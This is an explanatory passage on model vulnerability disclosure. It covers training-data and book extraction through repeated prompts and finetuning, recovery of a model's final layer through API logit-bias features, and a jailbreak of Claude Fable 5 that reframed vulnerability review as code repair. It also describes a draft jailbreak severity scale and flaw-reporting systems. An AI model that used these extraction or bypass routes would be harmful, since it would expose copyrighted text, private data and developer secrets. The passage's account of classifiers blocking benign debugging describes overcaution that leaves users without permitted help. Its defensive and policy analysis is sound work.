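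Dropbox also reported that some short requests kept GPT-4 busy for more than ten minutes, and argued that an attacker could use them to overload a service or run up its costs. OpenAI did not confirm this part of the report as a bug, but it added a time limit on its servers and a message advising customers to cap the length of replies. A count of confirmed bugs would therefore leave out this finding, even though the service changed in the way Dropbox wanted.

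Prompt filters are much less effective against attacks that use finetuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used finetuning to make GPT-3.5 continue text instead of chatting. They trained the model on 1,000 passages that the repeated-word attack had already extracted, then checked only for memorised text outside those passages. The share of replies containing such text rose from 0.3% to 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 1% to 20.5% for GPT-4. The finetuning experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

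That paper also raised the original count of passages extracted for $200 to 27,171. An automated search for phone numbers and email addresses found them in 9.5% of the outputs, compared with the original 16.9%, which had covered more kinds of personal information. OpenAI had patched the repeated-word attack by then, but the team thought the finetuning attack would be harder to stop without significant changes to the finetuning service.

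### Whole books in 2026

The models from the 2023 experiment are no longer in use, but newer models still memorise training data. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they had recovered long stretches of copyrighted books from four companies' models. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak.

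In its best runs with the first Harry Potter novel, the team recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. It needed 5,179 attempts to jailbreak GPT-4.1, compared with 258 for Claude, and recovered only 4% of the book because GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The team tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. The high figures therefore show what is possible for some famous books but are weak evidence about an average one.

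Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025 and promised to wait 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. On November 29, the team noticed that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. They did not attribute the removal to their report, and companies often retire older models for other reasons. When the disclosure window closed on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

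Two months later, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) returned to finetuning in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a writing-software company might reasonably choose. When given summaries of other books, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, and the longest unbroken copy exceeded 460 words. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

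The percentages need careful interpretation because the team made 100 attempts at each passage and counted every matching run of five words or more. In the tests on unrelated authors, about 77% of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten words, though comparisons with unrelated books showed that chance could not explain the results. In the strongest example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more. Before finetuning, its longest run from any of the 81 test books was 26 words.

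These experiments support the explanation that Nasr's team gave in 2023. Liu and colleagues also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version readily produced memorised text and the later one hardly did, but finetuning recovered most of it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) finds it very plausible that finetuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation in leading models. It adds that a fair test must look for text from the model's earlier training, not from the finetuning examples. Liu and colleagues did this by testing on books they had kept out of the finetuning.

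In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. Courts are still deciding what memorisation means for copyright. In two American cases the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction. A German court has ruled that text memorised inside a model can be an infringing copy, though that decision is under appeal. A developer that confirms a data extraction report may therefore provide evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to treat each report as a narrow problem with one kind of prompt.

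### Parameters through an API

Data extraction can also target a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid requests to the company's API.

The attack depends on the last step in a model's calculation. By that stage, the model has reduced everything it has read to a list of *h* numbers. It multiplies this list by a table of weights, **W**, to get a score for each of the *l* tokens that might come next:

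scores = **W** × (list of *h* numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the internal list, whose length, *h*, is known as the model's hidden dimension. For example, some versions of Meta's LLaMA have 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 4,096. The scores therefore cannot vary freely. Someone who measures enough of a paint shop's colours can work out that they are all mixed from three base paints. In the same way, an attacker who collects more than *h* lists of scores will find that every further list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is *h*.

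The attacker can also use the same data to recover **W** × **G**, where **G** is an unknown transformation. This product contains the structure of the layer **W** but not its exact numbers.

No company gave customers complete lists of token scores, but customers could reconstruct them by combining two features of OpenAI's API. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Programmers had good uses for both. Google's API was also vulnerable. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack did not work on its models.

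OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted any of its weights. For less than $20 in total, the team recovered the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5, they measured only the hidden dimension, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the measurements were correct but asked the team not to publish them for GPT-3.5. The team agreed and deleted the data.

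A blog post with the same title as the paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) gives the disclosure timeline. The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no practical use for it until October 2023. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after 90 days, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. The paper came out later that month.

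Both companies restricted requests that used logit bias and probabilities together. This made the attack about ten times more expensive but not impossible. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack but also broken legitimate applications. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate harm from exposing one layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

Another team had independently discovered the same leak but disagreed that it needed fixing. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), argues that the leak's benefits outweigh the harm to developers. For instance, customers can use the leak to check whether a company has quietly changed its model.

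Later work suggests the fix was gradual. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (June 2025) still described a way to recover token probabilities through OpenAI's API, using more requests. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the major models no longer accepted the specific requests used in the 2024 attack. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, cites the episode as evidence that an API's design directly determines how well a model's secrets are protected.

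### The cases compared

| Case and finder | Reported | Fixed | Published | What changed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in GPT-3, Preamble | May 3, 2022 | No recorded fix | September 22, 2022 | No recorded change | Language models remain vulnerable |
| Repeated word in ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues | August 30, 2023 | By about late November 2023 | November 28, 2023 | Filter on single repeated tokens | A variant worked in January 2024 |
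| Repeated phrase in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Breitenbach and Wood | January 24, 2024 | By January 29, 2024 | March 19, 2024 | Wider filter | Finetuning still revealed memorised text |
| Final layer of OpenAI models, Carlini and colleagues | December 2023 | March 3, 2024 | March 2024 | Limits on combining two API features | A slower method remained in 2025; major models had dropped the original requests by July 2026 |
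| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Aim Labs | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 11, 2025 | Microsoft's hosted service | ShadowLeak exposed a similar weakness in ChatGPT |
| Books from four models, Ahmed and colleagues | September 9, 2025 | Not on every system | January 2026 | Anthropic's chat application no longer offered one of the models | Still worked on some systems in December 2025 |

In these cases, developers fixed faults in an interface or product, but only partly fixed those in what a model had learned. For example, OpenAI blocked repeated words and then repeated phrases, but the memorised text stayed in the model. After Dropbox's report, OpenAI also added a time limit that dealt with slow requests without changing the model.

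OpenAI's first change to its API left a slower version of the parameter attack in place for at least 15 months, even though the attack depended only on which requests the company accepted. EchoLeak was both a product fault and a case of prompt injection, and Microsoft could close it because the attack needed a way to get data out of Copilot. Whether a vulnerability can be fixed seems to depend mostly on whether the attack needs something the developer can take away. Memorised text is harder to protect because it is already in the weights, and anyone who can prompt or finetune the model may be able to reach it.

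Six cases are too few to show how often either outcome occurs, and they are not independent. A. Feder Cooper, for example, co-wrote three of the studies in the table. Academic researchers also look for weaknesses that are new and hard to fix, because those make better papers. A developer that repairs a simple fault within a day may never mention it, so published cases probably make model vulnerabilities look harder to fix than they are. But some finders give up when a developer rejects or ignores their report, and the table also omits those unfixed flaws, which biases it in the other direction.

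## How serious is a jailbreak, and who decides?

The finders and developers in those cases decided between themselves how serious a flaw was and how long to wait. But in June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model off the market over a jailbreak that its developer, Anthropic, considered minor. Nobody involved had an agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic has since drafted a way to measure it.

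### The Fable 5 shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of this class of model as too dangerous for general release, so the safety of the public release depended heavily on those safeguards.

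Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past them within two days. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were a concern too.

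On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The formal directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

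The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

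Amazon seems to have told the developer first, as is usual, but there was hardly any disclosure window because the government knew about the jailbreak two days after the launch. Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so Anthropic may have had less than two days.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosure. Anthropic had privately shown her the report and asked for her opinion. In mid-June she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

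As she explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gathered open-source code with known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with planted ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (another Claude model) to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and the models did. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing the patches.

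A model has to find a bug before it can repair it, so, as Kahn points out, an attacker could use a request to repair bugs to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. Anthropic also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but these may be the same thing, because an obvious way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop.

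Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

These are the company's own tests, and it had a lot to gain from the result. They have some outside support from an open letter in which about 100 cybersecurity professionals said that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models could do similar reviews, and that security staff already used such models in their work. But the signatories Moussouris knew had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about what Amazon had found, though it is good evidence that these abilities were common in June 2026.

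### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Moussouris wrote that Amazon's researchers had not bypassed a guardrail. Anthropic accepted that they had bypassed one but said it hardly mattered. Both descriptions make sense given how Anthropic had set up its classifiers.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless in order to catch disguised attacks. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Someone who gets the model to answer a request within the margin has bypassed a safeguard, but may have obtained nothing dangerous.

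After the models returned, Anthropic published the categories behind these decisions. It prohibits help with ransomware, sabotage and similar attacks. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits or breaking into a system to test its security, because it cannot yet tell which users have permission to do this. It considers finding vulnerabilities that other models can find low-risk, and allows many of these requests but blocks a large share. Debugging and fixing known vulnerabilities are benign, so blocking them is probably a mistake.

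Most of what Amazon obtained was harmless by these categories. However, Anthropic published the categories after the dispute, so officials could not have consulted them in June.

The company also distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, but one that works on one model may fail on every other model.

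It is unclear how many behaviours a technique must unblock to count as a universal jailbreak, and Poireault reports that Anthropic and its partners were still looking for a standard definition. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. Its own staff, the American and British governments and several outside organisations had spent thousands of hours looking before the launch. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken the model. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported up to then to be minor.

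### Was the shutdown justified?

The administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. It had reason to take the report seriously. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Fable 5 failed. The safeguards were also the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic itself considered dangerous, and outsiders had bypassed them almost immediately.

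Weaker models found the same bugs, but that doesn't settle how serious the jailbreak was. The researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, which is a sensible way to check whether a request gets past a classifier. But such a test can't distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one if all the bugs are easy to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the bugs in Amazon's report. It doesn't show how Fable 5 would have handled the same request on code with much subtler faults.

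In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that any model with one must be recalled would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

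Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof does not establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they allow, so it does not excuse any particular one. But since no developer can fix every jailbreak, even when the alternative is to withdraw the model, someone has to decide which ones are serious enough to require a fix.

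The choice of models was also odd, because CyberScoop notes that the controls left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which had similar abilities to find and patch vulnerabilities. If officials were worried about AI finding bugs in general, Daybreak should have worried them too. The choice makes more sense if they feared that the same trick would eventually unlock everything Mythos could do.

Moussouris's main objection was the harm to defenders, who need a model that can fix a bug, explain the fix and test it. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between dozens of countries on exports of weapons and related technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and Moussouris was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

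Politics made all this harder to resolve. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who thought export limits on AI might sometimes be right, asked whether hostility to the company had driven the decision and called for a law with clear and consistent rules. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have helped bring on the controls.

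On the published evidence, Amazon's demonstration was too weak to justify a worldwide shutdown at 90 minutes' notice. It would have justified asking Anthropic to test the technique on harder code within a few days, with government testers present. The order may have hindered such testing, because it also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic responded with a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

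These are the developer's figures. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, verified the 99%, but Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but this is still Anthropic's summary of what CAISI concluded.

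A block rate of 99% is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, Anthropic might notice the failures and ban the account. The 99% figure also covers only one technique and does not measure how often a reworded version would be blocked.

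The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small error rate could matter because so few users are attackers. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests are attempts to use the jailbreak, and the classifier catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every attack it caught.

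Users blocked by mistake still get an answer, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This makes the mistakes less harmful, but it also makes the fix seem strange, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, an attacker interested in bugs like those in Amazon's report loses very little. The fix is useful mainly for bugs that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot.

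Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported technique, so she was wrong on the first point if that counts as a meaningful fix. But the change also made the model worse for defenders, as she had predicted. Anthropic probably could not have avoided this, because an attacker and a maintainer can send exactly the same request.

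### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. In early July it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

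| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
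| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak that takes expert prompting might produce an attack that would impress a professional hacker, while one that anyone can copy and paste might produce something useful only to a beginner.

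The assessor starts with capability gain. If the score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

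The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic says the assessor might raise it if the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need its own response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. The assessor could also raise it if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known flaw.

Adding up the scores alone would sometimes understate how serious a jailbreak is. Suppose a trusted finder secretly uses a jailbreak to discover one catastrophic bug in banking software, and the technique works on nothing else. It would score zero for breadth and zero for discoverability, so even the highest score for capability gain might leave it with a middling total. The power to raise the severity level deals with this case, but it also means the ratings of the most alarming jailbreaks may depend more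 on somebody's judgement than on the arithmetic.

Discoverability also makes the score depend on what the finder does. A jailbreak gets the lowest score on this axis while a trusted finder keeps it secret and the full score once the technique is public, so publishing a flaw can raise its severity score. This is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, but it could penalise finders who cooperate, because a developer may treat a secret jailbreak as less urgent.

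Severity is also difficult to score when a jailbreak is sold as part of a product. In a July 2026 case reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Buyers of such a tool do not need to know the jailbreak or have any skill at prompting. Assessors would have to decide whether to score the technique, which the seller may keep secret, or the product, which anyone with enough money can use.

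Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. It promised to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe category, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It also opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne and promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. The draft includes no severity level at which a government should order a model's withdrawal, which was the main point of disagreement in June.

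On this scale, the rating of Amazon's jailbreak depends heavily on capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. If the same request could get Fable 5 to find bugs that no other model can find, the other axes also count, and the final level could be quite high. The technique would get the full score for discoverability because it has been public since at least June 15, and asking a model to fix code takes no special skill with prompts.

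### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain capability gain. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, software that a huge number of Java programs use to log their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. Both count as severe because this would have given attackers a major advantage. In the third, the same discovery happens today, when every vulnerability scanner can detect Log4Shell. Although the model does the same thing in all three examples, the third jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because it adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

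A moving baseline helps by keeping security teams from rushing to block information that anyone can look up. CVSS, the system that gave curl's bug its score of 7.5, treats time differently. In version 4.0, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) puts the qualities of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users' environments into a "Base" group, and puts current threats and the user's environment into separate groups. Log4Shell's base score therefore stays the same while the assessment of the threat can change. The CJS scale combines the lasting and changing parts into one level, so a level means very little without a date.

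The baseline also depends on other companies. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 counts as less severe, even though Anthropic has repaired nothing. This is accurate in a sense, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. But if ten companies have similar models with similar jailbreaks, each company could correctly say that its own jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, because the other nine models offer the same thing. All ten jailbreaks would be rated CJS-0, even though attackers would have a capability they lacked a year earlier.

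Assessors could fix this fairly easily by publishing a second score against an older, fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of each year. They would also need a rule on whether to count rival models only when they answer without a jailbreak, or also when someone has jailbroken them. Anthropic stressed in June that other models found Amazon's bugs without any bypass. If jailbroken models counted too, a jailbreak of one company's model would make a similar jailbreak of another's score as less serious.

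### What the scale leaves out

The scale covers only help with cyberattacks, so it leaves out jailbreaks that get a model to give instructions for a biological weapon, write fraudulent emails or recite private training data. Prompt injection doesn't fit well either. The traveller whose assistant recommended the wrong hotel suffered an attack, but nobody gained any hacking ability from it.

It also ignores where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can change a company's live systems on its own. The same technique could be embarrassing in the first case and disastrous in the second. CVSS has measures that account for where a system runs, but Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do this extra work for jailbreaks, since most did not do it for CVSS.

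CVSS is a slightly discouraging precedent for other reasons too. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision process that considers, for example, whether attackers are already using a vulnerability. However, experts who spoke to CyberScoop thought most criticism of CVSS was unwarranted and that the score was still useful for quickly grasping a vulnerability's severity. These views are compatible if people use the score to describe a flaw and don't rely on it alone to decide the order of repairs.

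Security teams can supplement CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It relies on data from several companies that monitor the internet for attacks. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would be harder to produce, because attacks on a hosted model show up mainly in the developer's own records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, but outsiders cannot see that data to count the attacks.

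### Who should do the scoring?

Anthropic proposed the scale, runs the model and would presumably score many of the jailbreaks people report to it. Treating the score as a floor gives only limited protection against bias, because it stops the company from reducing a total afterwards but not from choosing low scores on each axis to begin with. Capability gain is the most important axis and one of the hardest for outsiders to check, because they would need to repeat the jailbreak on Fable 5 and compare the results with other models.

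There is still a good argument for letting developers rate severity themselves. In *CVSS is dead to us*, curl's Daniel Stenberg explains that the project stopped using CVSS scores and now chooses one of four severity levels itself. Stenberg thinks this serves users better than a CVSS calculator because curl's security team knows the code and how people use it. But curl's code is public, so anyone who disagrees with a rating can study the bug and say why. Ubuntu could publish a higher score for the SMB bug, and readers could compare the two. Few outsiders could do the same for a jailbreak of Fable 5, particularly if Anthropic has already blocked it.

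A government has less reason to play down a jailbreak, but in June officials acted without a published standard, and their directive gave no reasons that outsiders could examine. CAISI has the technical staff to do better, and it had tested Fable 5's safeguards. It could run the comparison between models and publish the result, although it might struggle to look independent when its parent department has already imposed controls.

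Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale to an outside organisation, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by July 2026. It covers a wider range of problems, such as corrupted training data and misbehaving AI agents. The critique's author is a founding member of that project, so has an interest in its success. The other founders include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several government agencies, so moving the scale there would not exclude the developers. The move might also prevent each company and regulator from inventing its own scale.

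Even a neutral owner of the scale might not settle disputes about individual scores. When a finder challenged curl's decision, MITRE could rule on it. Amazon and Anthropic had no comparable arbiter. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed would have suited the Fable 5 case well, but only if it could decide within days.

Anthropic has continued to refer to its draft and links to it in the documentation for a later model, Mythos 5.1. The main development since July came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November 2026. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared scale would make jailbreaks easier to compare between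 companies, but the developers would still set the standard for their own models.

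## Where can a finder report a flaw, and what do bug bounties pay for?

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it probably had little trouble getting the company to read its report on Fable 5. Most finders have no such connection. They can report a flaw to the model's developer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or a public database of AI failures, each with its own form and rules. Some developers also pay for reports, but usually not for jailbreaks.

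A report can easily go unanswered. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from SpaceXAI (then called xAI) and emailed the company's address for problems with its models. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave recount that the only response was automated. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many developers' models before release, yet the two have needed personal contacts inside companies to bring jailbreaks to the right team's attention.

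### Twelve reporting systems compared

The FLARE-AI study by Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to developers, with one each at Anthropic and Google and two at OpenAI. CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE run three more. The other five belong to groups that collect reports of AI failures from any company, such as the AI Incident Database and Mozilla's 0DIN. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and identified five problems.

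Finders often don't know where to report a flaw. Many AI researchers had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more didn't know about the coordinators. They were also unsure what would happen to a report after they sent it. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.

The systems also differ in what they accept. Some take only vulnerabilities, while others take only incidents that have already happened. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories but accepts only three of them in its reward programme, and it directs reports of harmful content elsewhere.

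Reporting forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. A long form helps the recipient but may put off the finder, and it can still omit important questions. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a finder has published the flaw or is about to, yet only the CERT/CC and Google forms cover this.

The team also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both of them. A finder who wants to warn several companies has to fill in a separate form for each, mostly with the same information.

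The last problem is that some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a finder who saves one or attaches it to a report may be committing a crime, whatever their motive. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this in its form.

### One report through the FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI is also the name of an open-source reporting form that the team built to deal with these problems. The paper's worked example is a mock report, dated September 2025, of the attack that recovered the final layer of some OpenAI models through the company's API.

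The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions on the form: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form blocks the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the finder is reporting an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next.

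In the example, the answers are yes, yes and no. The first answer is debatable because Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate harm from exposing one layer, so even specialists may sort the same flaw differently.

Next, the finder selects the affected system, in this case GPT-3.5 Turbo, and can leave contact details. The form shows the developer's relevant policies so the finder can say which one the flaw violates. The finder then describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it, and rates how severe and common it is. In this example, the finder rates the attack "high" in severity and "uncommon", and plans to publish within 30 days. Only six fields are required, but a thorough report can fill about 30.

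In the eighth and final step, the software turns the answers into a file with a standard label on each piece of information, so a developer's systems can read and sort the report without anyone retyping it. The software can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so the finder can download the file and do nothing more, or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, which helps only if the finder knows which models are affected. The example's disclosure plan lists OpenAI and a general flaw database but leaves out Google, whose API was vulnerable to the same attack.

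There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. In the only trials so far, security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. These trials are good evidence that the form became easier to use, but a clear report doesn't help if the developer ignores it, as SpaceXAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's email.

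The experts were also mostly from North America and Europe. The form doesn't produce reports in the formats that particular regulators require, and Longpre and colleagues worry that small developers may struggle to handle machine-readable reports.

### The 2025 proposal

FLARE-AI carries out part of a plan that many of the people behind it published in 2025. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Finders would use a standard report that includes statistics on how often a bad output appears. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, and would pay for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

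The plan also called for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including hosting services and companies that build apps on the model. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and handle developers' requests for more time.

FLARE-AI provides the standard report and a way to deliver it, but it has no staff to negotiate dates or settle disagreements. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent body to do this. They also wanted it to grade jailbreaks and pay finders with money from the developers.

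### Current bounties

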